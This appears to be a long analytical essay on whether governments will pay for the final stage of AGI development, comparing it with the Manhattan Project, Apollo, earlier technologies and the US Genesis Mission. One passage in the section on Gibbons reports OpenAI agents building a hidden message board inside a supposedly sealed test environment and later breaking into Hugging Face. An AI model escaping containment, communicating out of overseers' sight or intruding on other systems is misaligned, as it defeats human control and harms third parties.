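The first public money for the work was $6,000 in February 1940, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In November 1941 a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated that separating enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion, would cost $50–100 million. The committee put the critical mass, the minimum amount needed, at anything from 2 to 100 kilograms, Atomic Archive reports.

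Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime scientific research, asked for far more a year later. In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), he estimated that the whole programme would cost about $400 million, including $150 million for a plant to enrich uranium and $100 million for reactors to make plutonium, the other bomb material. He warned that nobody could work out the exact amount "even approximately", and the final cost was five times his estimate. President Roosevelt approved the plan on 28 December 1942, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office.

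Cost estimates rose partly because scientists revised how much material a bomb would need. In June 1942 they thought it would take 5 to 10 kilograms. By December they thought that 15 kilograms was the minimum and 25 kilograms the right size for an efficient explosion, so the plants had to be much bigger. Bush had also hoped to narrow the four production methods under study to one or two, but he kept three because he couldn't tell which would work. He predicted the date much more accurately than the cost. He saw a good chance that production would start by the middle of 1945, and the first test took place on 16 July of that year.

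Physicists had worked out the essentials of fission theory by the summer of 1942, according to Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*. The biggest remaining obstacle was enrichment, which means separating uranium-235 from the far more common uranium-238. Niels Bohr had thought this impossible unless the whole United States became one giant factory. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were the largest factories under one roof in the world, and the project used a sizeable fraction of the country's electricity.

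Private companies did much of the work, but the government carried the cost and the risk. DuPont, for example, built the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state. Bush recommended contracts under which the government would pay for everything and cover the companies against any loss, including claims over injuries and deaths.

Congress knew very little about the Manhattan Project. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", so the early money came from funds that the president could spend at his discretion. Later money came from the army's budget. Patterson (1945), then under secretary of war, named two sources, the Corps of Engineers and a fund for "Expediting Production". In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew, according to Statecraft's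 *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. When Senator Harry Truman began asking about the spending, the secretary of war persuaded him to stop, according to National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

The Manhattan Project's cost was easier to hide in the middle of an enormous war. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the cost of the four bombs at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, an average of $5 billion each. The whole war cost the United States about $3.3 trillion, so the bomb accounted for roughly 0.6% of the total, a third of what the country spent on tanks.

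### A forecast, a measure of scale and a recommendation

Aschenbrenner expects American officials to pay for AGI as they paid for the bomb. Berg and Ho use the Manhattan Project only to estimate how much compute the same share of the economy would buy today. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the project. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) also draws recommendations from it, but these are to develop talent and fund research steadily. A government could follow them for decades without starting a crash programme.

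Many criticisms apply to only one of these uses. Common Dreams warns that a second Manhattan Project could push the world into catastrophe. That is a reason for a government not to start one, but governments sometimes do dangerous things, so the forecast that one will do so could still be right.

Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the Manhattan Project and AI development polar opposites because the US government initiated and oversaw all the work on the bomb. This is a serious problem for the forecast. The government had been paying since 1940, when the work was still tiny, and there was no private bomb project for it to take over. The Manhattan Project therefore isn't an example of a state finishing something that investors had begun. Berg and Ho's calculation would come out the same whoever had started the project.

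The measure of scale has a different weakness. A "Manhattan-sized" budget is ambiguous because the project's $2 billion can be converted into today's money in several ways. Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* gives a range of $30–50 billion. By that measure, OpenAI's commitment to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 is already as large as the whole project. Matching the project's peak-year share of GDP, however, would cost $122 billion for that year alone, several times what any developer spends on research.

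### Martin and Halina's five differences

In their 2019 essay *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina objected to the growing number of calls for a crash programme in AI. They argued that people who invoke the Manhattan Project rely on the authority of a famous success without showing that AI resembles it. They named five differences and one similarity.

Martin and Halina first argued that a crash AI programme would be a much riskier investment than the Manhattan Project, which by 1942 could rely on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics. AI researchers had no comparable understanding of intelligence, human or artificial. They still have no agreed theory of it, but this has mattered less than Martin and Halina expected, because developers have found that more compute and data improve their models even when nobody can fully explain why. The physics of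 1942 was also less settled than Martin and Halina suggest. Bush's report put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95% or better and left open the possibility that plutonium wouldn't explode at all.

The bomb was also a clearly defined problem. Once physicists knew that enough of the right material would explode, they had to make the material and bring it together, and after the first test everyone knew that they had succeeded. Martin and Halina pointed out that researchers couldn't agree on how they would recognise AGI, and they still can't in 2026. This difference matters for funding because Bush could work out from his goal what factories to order. One bomb a month required about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so he needed a plant that produced roughly a kilogram a day. A government that wanted AGI wouldn't know how many chips to buy.

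In 1941, Compton's committee knew almost as little about the critical mass as AI researchers know about the compute needed to reach AGI. The top of the committee's range was 50 times the bottom. Further research narrowed that range within about a year, but AI researchers don't have an experiment that would do the same for their estimates.

The Manhattan Project also differed from AI development in its workforce. Many of the best physicists in Central Europe had fled to the United States in the 1930s, and the war allowed the government to put nearly everyone with the relevant skills to work on a single goal. AI experts work for rival companies that want to make a profit. This difference is as strong now as it was in 2019. It also limits what a government could achieve by pooling compute, since it is easier to requisition chips than researchers, who might resign.

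Martin and Halina's point about money has held up worst. They put the Manhattan Project's cost at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars and thought that only a wealthy state could provide that much for one technical project, probably only in wartime. Congress had cancelled a particle accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993 when its cost reached $12 billion. Martin and Halina thought worldwide investment in AI might reach the scale of the Manhattan Project over several decades. In 2026 the four largest technology companies planned to invest that much about every two weeks, though not all of it in AI. The companies are rivals with separate projects, so the money is less concentrated than it was in 1942. But the budgets have grown without government money, which weakens the case for state funding even though their size makes AI look more like the Manhattan Project.

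Their last difference was urgency. The scientists feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, and Bush thought Germany might be as much as a year ahead. In 2019 no fear about AI was comparable. By February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Some of this alarm may be self-interested. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to argue for military contracts and lighter regulation, and says that the idea may misrepresent China's aims.

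Mistaken fear can still lead governments to spend heavily, though. Germany never put serious resources into a bomb, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the American project. So the question is how frightened officials are. They talk about a race, but they have also allowed exports of some advanced chips to China. A Foreign Affairs article, summarised in Russian in Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, says that recent incidents with AI models are too remote from most people's lives, and have done too little damage, to create lasting political pressure. Urgency has grown since 2019 but has not reached the level of 1942.

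Martin and Halina accepted one similarity. They expect AI researchers to have as little say over how others use their work as the Manhattan Project's physicists had. In 1945 a group of physicists in Chicago urged the government in the Franck Report not to use the bomb in war, and predicted an arms race, but the government used the bomb on two cities.

How closely AI development resembles the Manhattan Project depends partly on who pays, and the resemblance would be stronger if the state paid for the final stage. The physicists worked for the government on a weapon it owned. Anthropic owns its models and was able to refuse to let the Pentagon use them for certain purposes, although it lost a contract as a result. A developer that got most of its money from the government would find it harder to refuse.

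Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI to the electrical grid, which private companies began building piece by piece and which governments later had to regulate before it could work on a large scale. If they are right, governments will get involved late, as in Aschenbrenner's forecast, but mainly to write rules.

### Gibbons on authority and safekeeping

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026), Gibbons argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are steering AI policy in the wrong direction. She looks at who can make decisions about the technology, how its owners keep it safe, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project.

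In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar personal power over the release of models that might eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons finds the comparison useful up to a point, because it draws attention to the danger of relying on one person's judgement. But voters elect the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, whereas a chief executive answers to investors. People who think of AI labs as nuclear commands may therefore assume safeguards that don't exist, so Gibbons wants regulation that applies to every company.

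Her other main example is what the US military calls "surety", which means keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. Nuclear states guard their weapons and try to make unauthorised use impossible, whereas AI companies make money by getting their models to as many users as they can. Unlike warheads, AI agents can also act on their own. Before OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, they had set up their own message board in a supposedly sealed test environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Gibbons concludes that companies need much stricter test environments and may have to delay the release of their most capable models.

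These arguments are about governing AI, and most would apply whether the government or private investors paid for it. She also recalls that Albert Einstein later considered his greatest regret to be signing the 1939 letter that urged Roosevelt to take uranium research seriously. His regret is a warning against the recommendation, but it doesn't make a government less likely to repeat Roosevelt's decision, since Roosevelt made it without knowing how Einstein would later feel.

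Two other criticisms of the nuclear comparison are more relevant to this forecast. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, says that governments have already missed their chance to monopolise AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even one crude bomb changes its position in the world, while AI becomes more valuable by degrees. If so, a government can get most of the benefit by buying a model slightly behind the best, so it has less reason to pay for the final stage of development. The exception would be a system that could rapidly improve itself, because a small lead might then quickly become a large one.

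### Secrecy and cost

Wellerstein (2013) wrote *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, in response to calls for a Manhattan Project for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and much else. He points out that nobody could have publicly called for the original, because officials would have silenced them. Secrecy affected everything about the project, and he thinks its admirers forget the drawbacks.

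Secrecy hid the Manhattan Project's overspending, since almost nobody outside the project could compare the rising bills with Vannevar Bush's estimate. It also let the project's purpose change without much debate. The scientists had begun the work to deter Germany, but by the end the government intended to use the bombs whether or not the enemy had any, and the target had become Japan. Fewer than a dozen people decided wartime policy. The secrecy did not keep out Soviet spies.

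A government that started an AI project today might well repeat the Manhattan Project's overspending. If Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized project, budgeted at $732 billion over three years, overran by the same factor, it would cost about $3.7 trillion, or 12% of one year's GDP. Investors in a private company are supposed to prevent this by refusing to put in more money, though they don't always do so in time.

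Roosevelt didn't need to persuade Congress that an untested weapon was worth $2 billion, but hiding the money would be much harder now. Spending the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP for a single year would take about 8% of the present US discretionary budget. Congress would notice, so it would probably have to vote for the project knowingly, and opponents could campaign against it. Wellerstein's essay is mainly a case against the recommendation, but this difference also makes the forecast less likely to come true.

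### Mostly engineering

In the Scientific American essay, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar develops Wellerstein's argument on technical grounds. He says the bomb was far more a feat of engineering and practical chemistry than of physics. Building it meant getting huge magnets and pumps to work, handling difficult uranium compounds and shaping explosives precisely enough to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. That last method was completely new, so the project required some invention, but the people working on it knew what they were trying to make. He contrasts this with the American project to map the brain, which aimed to find out how the brain works. The equivalent in physics would be the small-scale research of the 1930s.

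According to Wellerstein's figures, the Manhattan Project spent little of its money on science. About 80% went to the production sites, Oak Ridge and Hanford, and 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the bomb.

Jogalekar was criticizing loose comparisons, but by his argument frontier AI looks more like the Manhattan Project than brain mapping does. Most of the money for AI also goes on machines, and most of the work of a large training run is getting an enormous number of them to operate together. The resemblance is close if the field has reached Levin and Maas's runway, but if it hasn't, Jogalekar's objection applies in full.

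He also found it hard to imagine companies supporting a government project as DuPont had, because so many had closed or shrunk their research laboratories. AI companies, by contrast, now have the laboratories, staff and machines, and it's less clear what they would need the government for.

### The case for the comparison

Levin and Maas, who had read the early critics, accepted in 2020 that AI research was more open than wartime physics and that its basic science was much less mature. But they replied that these differences "need not remain true forever", so the analogy might hold later.

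Events have partly proved them right. Developers now keep many of their methods secret, although to protect themselves from competitors. Spending has passed the level that seemed to require a state, and some of the scientific uncertainty has gone. But the reply applies to only some of the differences Martin and Halina identify. Researchers could come closer to agreeing on what AGI is, and a crisis could make officials more frightened. It is harder to see how a government could gather most of the world's AI experts into one project.

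The reply also needs care because defenders of the comparison can always say that any missing conditions for a Manhattan Project will appear later. Levin and Maas themselves give an example of a government that acted too soon. From 1983 to 1993, the US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, in pursuit of what people would now call AGI, but it had underestimated how much basic research remained.

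A stronger defence again compares chips with enrichment plants, but on cost rather than control. Each accounts for most of its project's spending and uses a great deal of electricity, and each turns money into progress more reliably than hiring does. As Levin and Maas point out, doubling the number of senior researchers won't necessarily double the discoveries, but a developer with twice the money can buy roughly twice the hardware. In 1942 the theory was mostly in place and the United States lacked the plants. AI developers are in a similar position if they already have the right methods and lack only compute.

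The comparison explains why the final stage might be expensive, but it doesn't show that a government will have to pay. The government had to build enrichment plants because nobody sold enriched uranium in 1942, whereas a developer with enough money can buy or rent AI chips. An enrichment plant was useful to only one customer. The owner of a data centre can rent it out if a training run fails, so a bank can lend against it. A bank could hardly have lent against a half-built plant at Oak Ridge that might never produce a bomb.

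Another partial defence concerns the motives of the people doing the work. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, asks why scientists kept building a weapon they knew might destroy humanity, and finds that their reasons resemble those of AI developers today. He thinks superintelligence will very probably follow if it is technically possible. This resemblance makes the history of the bomb useful for predicting whether developers will stop, but not for predicting where their money will come from.

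### Why the state had to pay in 1942

Five features of the bomb project made the government its only plausible funder. The table's judgements about AI refer to late 2026.

| Feature in 1942 | Does it hold for AI now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No commercial customer | No | OpenAI and Anthropic took in about $27 billion in the third quarter |
| Wartime urgency | Partly | Officials talk of a race, but spend and trade as in peacetime |
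| One defined goal | Mostly not | Developers can aim for better models, but nobody agrees on a test for AGI |
| No private body able to pay | No, at present budgets | Large companies already invest more than the project cost, though the price of AGI is unknown |
| Secrecy | Partly | Developers hide their methods, but sell their models and disclose much of their spending |

The customers matter most, because private companies' ability to pay depends heavily on them. In 1942 Bush saw one possible product besides the bomb, which was nuclear power. He told Roosevelt that it might one day drive ships or supply electricity where there was no coal, oil or water power. But nobody had built a reactor that could do this, and he thought the power might not be especially cheap. No investor could have relied on it to repay $2 billion within a few years. AI investors can lose money too, but AI companies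 already have a product and paying customers.

A clearer goal alone wouldn't lead governments to fund AGI development. If researchers agreed on exactly how to build AGI, private investors would find the project less risky and might invest more. But a government facing wartime urgency may pay for speed that no investor would consider worthwhile.

Some of the missing features could also return together. Officials might decide that the most capable models need the same safekeeping as nuclear weapons, which Gibbons says would be appropriate if the models are as dangerous as some experts claim. Developers could then no longer sell their best models to the public, investors would be less willing to pay for the next ones, and the work would have to be secret. The government might have to fund the work or let it stop. It could indemnify developers against legal claims, as Bush proposed for the bomb's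 contractors, but that wouldn't replace the lost sales.

The government could also end up paying to protect the economy, a reason that had no counterpart in 1942. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that the way investors finance AI separates it from the Manhattan Project. He cites a colleague's observation that Roosevelt could have cancelled the bomb without causing a stock market crash, whereas the American economy now depends heavily on the AI boom. If private money began to run out, a government might support AI developers to protect pensions, banks and jobs, even if it doubted that AGI was close.

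## Who paid for the last stage of earlier technologies

The atomic bomb is an extreme precedent, because one government paid for almost everything and was also the only customer. Other large technologies had more mixed funding. The table divides the history of eight of them into early research, the first working system and the spread to wide use. Building the first working system is the closest match to the final stage of AI development, since both end when the system works. Most entries follow *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006), a lecture by the economist Vernon Ruttan based on his book of the same name.

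| Technology | Early research | First working system | Spread to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Private | Private (Edison) | Mostly private utilities |
| Electronic computers | Mostly universities | Public (US Army) | Military orders, then businesses |
| Integrated circuits | Mixed (the army paid about half of Bell Laboratories' transistor development by 1953) | Private (Texas Instruments and Fairchild) | Military orders, then businesses |
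| Jet aircraft | Mostly private | Mixed (private prototypes, then air ministries) | Air forces, then airlines |
| Internet | Public (US defence department) | Public (the same) | Private from the mid-1990s |
| Nuclear power | Universities, then the bomb project | Mostly public (US Navy and Atomic Energy Commission) | Utilities, until expansion stopped in the 1970s |
| Apollo | Public (German and US military rockets) | Public (about $25 billion) | None |
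| Human genome | Public agencies and foundations | Both (about $3 billion public, about $300 million from Celera) | Both |

### Technologies that began with private money

Electricity is the only technology in the table that private investors paid for at nearly every stage. Thomas Edison set up a research team at Menlo Park in 1876 to develop a system for generating and distributing power, and utilities spread it over the next half-century. The utilities could sell electric light from their first power stations, so income from each stage helped pay for the next.

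Jet aircraft come closer to the order that some writers predict for AI, in which investors start the work and the state pays for the expensive part. Nintil's *Is war necessary for economic growth?*, a review of Ruttan's book, describes how the British engineer Frank Whittle began with his own money because the Air Ministry thought his engine too radical. Former air force officers and an investment firm then backed him, but an established manufacturer turned down his request for £60,000. In Germany, the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel paid for a similar engine. Once the two countries' air ministries took the engines seriously, they began paying for them, for use in military aircraft.

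Jet airliners came later, again with military help. Boeing's engineers began considering one in the late 1940s, but it was doubtful that early sales would cover the cost of development. According to Ruttan, an Air Force contract for a jet tanker solved the problem, and the airliner became the Boeing 707. Private investment in the jet engine was tiny at the start, though, and Whittle's backers had not built an industry that then became too expensive for them to fund, as AI investors might.

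Companies also invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, made the first transistor in 1947, and Texas Instruments and Fairchild each found a way to combine transistors about a decade later. Between these inventions, the US Army Signal Corps helped pay for transistor research and subsidised factories for several manufacturers. Ruttan estimates that defence agencies and their contractors still accounted for almost 80% of semiconductor sales in 1960.

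### Technologies that began with public money

The US Army paid for ENIAC, an early general-purpose electronic computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1946. Its designers then started a company, but Remington Rand, which bought it, showed little enthusiasm for commercial computers. IBM entered the market during the Korean War with a machine it first called the Defense Calculator. IBM's later work on an Air Force system for detecting enemy aircraft encouraged it to build commercial computers with transistors.

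Government supported the internet for longer. DARPA, then called ARPA, paid for the computer network ARPANET and demonstrated it publicly in October 1972. Ruttan thinks no other organisation, public or private, was willing to pay for this early work. Private companies took over running the internet only in the mid-1990s, when easy-to-use browsers attracted ordinary users.

Nuclear power grew out of the bomb project and a navy programme to build reactors for submarines. The Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency, worked with a local utility on the first American demonstration plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. Utilities later ordered many reactors but did little research of their own, and Ruttan says they treated a reactor as just another way to boil water.

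### Ruttan's thesis

Ruttan concludes from cases like these that military research and purchasing were a major source of several general-purpose technologies, which many industries use and improve. He emphasizes purchasing. A new product is usually expensive at first and gets cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, so somebody has to buy the expensive early units. Suppose the cost of a chip falls by 20% each time total output doubles. After ten doublings, from 1,000 chips to about a million, each chip costs only 11% of what it did at first. An army that needs chips for missiles will pay the high early price, while a radio manufacturer may prefer to wait until chips are cheaper.

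Ruttan also argues that private investors are too impatient. In the book, Ruttan estimates that getting from a discovery or invention to a commercially viable product took roughly 15 to 30 years. Company managers almost never have money they can invest for even ten years without a return, and a company can't capture all the benefits of a technology that its competitors will also use. In a later paper, Ruttan (2008) infers from economic theory that public investment in such technologies is necessary to sustain growth.

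The book includes an imaginary history in which the Second World War and the Cold War had no effect on computing. The first commercial electronic computer arrives in 1960 instead of 1952, Fairchild's type of integrated circuit in 1968 instead of 1958, and the web browser in 2002 instead of 1990. Ruttan admits that these dates are subjective. If they are roughly right, military money brought each technology forward by eight to twelve years, but private companies and civilian agencies would eventually have developed them anyway. This is close to Levin and Maas's argument about the runway, where a government pays mainly for speed.

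Ruttan's forecast has held up less well than his history. In 2006 he thought private companies couldn't be relied on to produce major new general-purpose technologies, and he expected the next half-century of American technology to bring mostly incremental improvements. AI companies have since raised enormous sums for the kind of technology he had in mind. But DARPA had supported AI research since the early 1960s, as Ruttan noted, so these companies also built on work that the public had paid for.

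### Would someone else have paid?

Military funding of a technology doesn't prove that nobody else would have paid for it. Brauer (2007), in *Review article*, makes this objection to Ruttan's book and adds that military money may have pulled researchers away from civilian work. Inventors in Iowa and Berlin had working digital computers by 1941, before ENIAC. In Brauer's view, the war simply provided a rich sponsor for something scientists already wanted to build. Crooked Timber's *War and Technological Progress* makes a similar point about what the same money and people could have produced elsewhere.

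Brauer suggests that the military may have chosen the wrong technologies. Before the First World War, German airships had carried some 40,000 passengers. They proved too easy to shoot down, but that matters little to an airline, so he wonders whether people might otherwise be flying in airships today. This is only speculation, and hydrogen airships had other problems, but it shows how hard it is to say what would have happened without military buyers.

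The objection refutes the claim that war was necessary, but it is weaker against the claim that public money was necessary. Brauer suggests that the National Science Foundation, which took over some of the network research in the 1980s, could have paid for the internet instead. But the foundation is a government agency, so its money would also have been public. Bell Laboratories is better evidence for private funding, though it belonged to a monopoly that had enough money to wait for results.

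### Public money early, private money late

Private money became more important towards the end in six of the eight cases. Computers, the internet and nuclear power began largely with public or university money, and customers later took over the funding. Integrated circuits and jets began in companies, then received heavy military support, and were later sold to civilian buyers. Sequencing the human genome was a public project that a private company joined near the end.

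AI has so far followed the same order, with government research grants first and billions in private investment later. People who expect governments to pay for the final stage are therefore predicting an extra step, in which public money returns after private investors have built a large industry. That did not happen with any of the eight technologies on anything like the scale of AI.

Governments have usually paid for the early stages of a technology and companies for the later ones. Early research is risky, and a company that pays for it may see others profit, but once a technology works, its owner can sell it. If this explains the pattern, who pays for the final stage of AI development depends on whether developers will be able to sell what it produces.

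### Apollo, the genome and the missing customer

Apollo, the American programme that put people on the moon in 1969, is the clearest exception to the usual order, because the government paid from beginning to end. The rockets came from military work, which Ruttan traces to the German engineers who built the V-2 missile and then moved to the US Army. NASA, a civilian agency, ran the programme and gave most of the work to private contractors.

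The Apollo program shows that a democracy can pay for a vast technical project openly and outside a world war, unlike the atomic bomb. President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing in 1961, and Congress voted publicly for the money. But the goal was far clearer than AGI, and fear of falling behind the Soviet Union was a major reason the funding continued. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. The last astronauts left the moon in 1972, and nobody outside government took over the cost because there were no private buyers for moon landings.

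The Human Genome Project had possible customers from the start, since drug companies wanted the sequence of human DNA. Governments and charities began it in 1990, with a plan to spend about $3 billion over 15 years. In 1998 the scientist Craig Venter helped found Celera, a company that promised to finish sooner and for much less. It used a faster method, breaking the whole genome into small pieces and reassembling them by computer. The public project sped up in response, and the two sides announced their drafts jointly in June 2000.

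Celera's low cost is a poor guide to what the whole job would have cost a private company, because Celera had newer machines and used the public project's data alongside its own. Celera planned to charge for access to its database, but the public project gave its results away, which made that access much harder to sell. A government can weaken the case for private investment by funding the same work. If a state released a free model as good as the best commercial ones, AI companies could have the same problem.

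Neither the atomic bomb nor Apollo had a private customer, and the US government paid for both until they were finished. This fits the idea that the government paid because there was no private customer. But in both cases the country also faced a hostile rival and a deadline, and two cases aren't enough to tell which of these factors made the difference.

Other cases show that having possible customers isn't always enough to get companies to invest. Airlines were already flying passengers in propeller aircraft when Boeing was considering its jet, and utilities were already selling electricity when the government built its first reactors. Companies held back because they doubted sales would cover the cost soon enough. While costs are low, though, people can fund a technology without profit as their main goal. Nintil quotes Ruttan's observation that wealthy hobbyists, who cared more about flying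 than about profit, founded or financed many early aircraft companies.

A better test is whether investors expect to recover the remaining cost from customers within a few years. AI developers pass this test now because they can sell each new model while they work on the next. They might fail it if the next step suddenly cost ten times as much, or if the government banned them from selling the result.

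### Two earlier attempts to build AI with public money

Governments have already tried to buy a breakthrough in AI. Japan's trade ministry started its Fifth Generation project in 1982, and American worries about the project helped DARPA win support for its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983.

The Japanese project set out to build a new kind of computer for reasoning. Programmers would give the machine facts and logical rules, and many processors working at once would deduce what followed. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, and says the project employed about 100 young engineers. They built five models of the machine, one of which had 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. The hardware worked, but businesses never adopted it widely.

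DARPA spent more than twice as much, about $1 billion over ten years. It funded faster chips and computers, and it promised each of the armed services something practical. The Army would get vehicles that drove themselves, the Navy would get software to help commanders run a battle, and the Air Force would get a computer assistant for its pilots. John Alic's *Computer technology*, a 2003 review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, describes how its goals kept changing. Managers tried at least eight different ways of organising it. After about 1990 it was absorbed into a larger effort to build supercomputers, which had little to do with machine intelligence.

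Few civilian products had come out of the Strategic Computing programme by 2003. Thinking Machines, which made the programme's best-known computers, sold 90% of them to federal agencies or defence contractors before going bankrupt. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the history that Alic reviewed, found that even veterans of the programme disagreed about what it had aimed to do and what it had achieved.

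Both programmes produced some lasting benefits. The Good Science Project credits a DARPA service called MOSIS with making experimental chips much cheaper for researchers. The Japanese project trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers, according to a 1992 New York Times report that Watkins summarises. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven thought the most valuable part was the planning, which brought leading experts together and spread their conclusions through Japanese industry. However, his report is in the project's own archive, and good planning is a modest benefit for ¥54 billion of spending.

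Money couldn't make up for methods that weren't ready. Both programmes relied heavily on systems that reasoned from rules written by people, whereas today's leading models learn from huge amounts of data. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of the DARPA programme's history, suggests that the bottlenecks may have been impossible to overcome at the time. Levin and Maas conclude that the DARPA programme began too early, and their conclusion fits the Japanese one as well. Private investors also lost money on rule-based systems in the 1980s, so governments weren't alone in this mistake.

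The two failures are much weaker evidence about whether a government could complete the final stage. Neither programme came close to that stage, and both were small. DARPA's $100 million a year was about 0.002% of US GDP, roughly a two-hundredth of the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. About one month of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget would cover the cost of both programmes, even after adjusting for inflation.

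Fear of a rival can persuade a government to fund AI, but the result may still be a modest research programme. The United States responded to Japan with an AI programme that never approached the size of Apollo. The people running it also had to keep satisfying the armed services, which, as Alic explains, have little patience for research without a clear use in weapons. A state project to build AGI might face the same pressure to produce something useful before it was finished.

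Bowen's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* points out that while DARPA was spending heavily on AI, Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support. Bowen wonders what would have happened if DARPA's programme had funded networks instead. But nobody could have known in 1983 whether AI or networks would produce results first, and Berners-Lee was working at CERN, which European governments funded.

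### Why eight cases can't give a probability

The table is a poor basis for forecasting whether public money will pay for the first working AGI. Public money clearly paid for the first working system in four of the eight cases, but even if the eight were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The count also depends on judgement, because jets and the genome had both public and private funding. Including them as public would raise the total to six.

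The sample is also skewed toward famous technologies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments paid for 20 of 100 major technologies and private investors paid for the other 80. If half of the government projects and a tenth of the private ones became famous, a list of famous technologies would have ten government projects and eight private ones. Governments would seem to have paid for 56% of major technologies, when they really paid for 20%. Moon landings and bombs make better stories than the shipping container, one of the technologies Brauer says Ruttan should have considered.

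A list of successful technologies also leaves out failures, which makes crash programmes look more reliable than they are. Ruttan mentions the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that President Reagan announced in 1983. It received several times the resources of the Manhattan Project, but two decades later Ruttan could find no credible prospect of a major commercial product.

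The cases also aren't independent. Most of them got their decisive public money from the United States between 1940 and 1970, when the country was fighting one world war or preparing for another. They may be closer to one observation of how a superpower behaves under threat than to eight observations of how people pay for technology. Ruttan doubted that those conditions would return without a major war or the threat of one.

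Adding a single case to the table, the supersonic airliner, can change the conclusion. Airlines were thriving in the 1960s, but a supersonic airliner would cost more to develop than manufacturers were willing to risk. The British and French governments paid for Concorde, and only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service. The US government covered most of the cost of a competing Boeing design until Congress ended the funding in 1971, and Boeing then gave up. Neither project produced a profitable aircraft. They fit the prediction for AI better than anything in the table because an established industry with paying customers wanted public money for its next step.

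## What the US government has funded, bought and threatened

The US government paid for most of Boeing's supersonic airliner until Congress stopped approving the money. Congress hasn't yet approved anything comparable for frontier AI, although one of its advisory bodies asked it to.

### The commission's Manhattan Project

In its November 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It said Congress should authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defence give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority ratings for defence orders, which would require suppliers to serve the project before almost anyone else.

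This is the most direct official American proposal for state funding of the final stage. The government would pay companies to do the work, much as it paid DuPont at Hanford. But the commission didn't name a budget, and the result of the working test depends on its size. Contracts worth $5 billion a year would cover only a fifth of what OpenAI alone probably spends on research compute, while a budget at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cover any single developer's research several times over. Two years later, Congress had not created the programme or appropriated any money for it.

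### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads, is the closest thing the US has to a national AI project. It aims to use AI to double American scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Officials initially compared it to the Manhattan Project, but a president can't appropriate money by executive order, and Congress has been much less generous than it was in the 1940s.

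The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 fiscal year. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November 2026 a Senate committee proposed capping Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. The same draft would give the department $54.2 billion in total, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*, so Genesis would get less than 1% of it. At the end of November, Congress had not passed the budget, and a stopgap law was keeping the department at its 2026 funding level until 11 December.

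About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. Zhang mentions reports that the office of Darío Gil, who runs the mission, was diverting research funds to it, so some of this may be existing research money. Gil disputes the reports, but he told FedScoop that the mission is "limited by funding".

The money goes to projects that use AI for science. The Energy Department selected 297 of them in the first year, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Twelve of the larger ones shared $159 million in October 2026, an average of about $13 million each. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026), one team will build a computer model of a fusion device, another wants to cut the time it takes to design specialised chips from months to minutes,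 and a third will develop tools for designing enzymes. None of the twelve is an attempt to train a leading general-purpose model.

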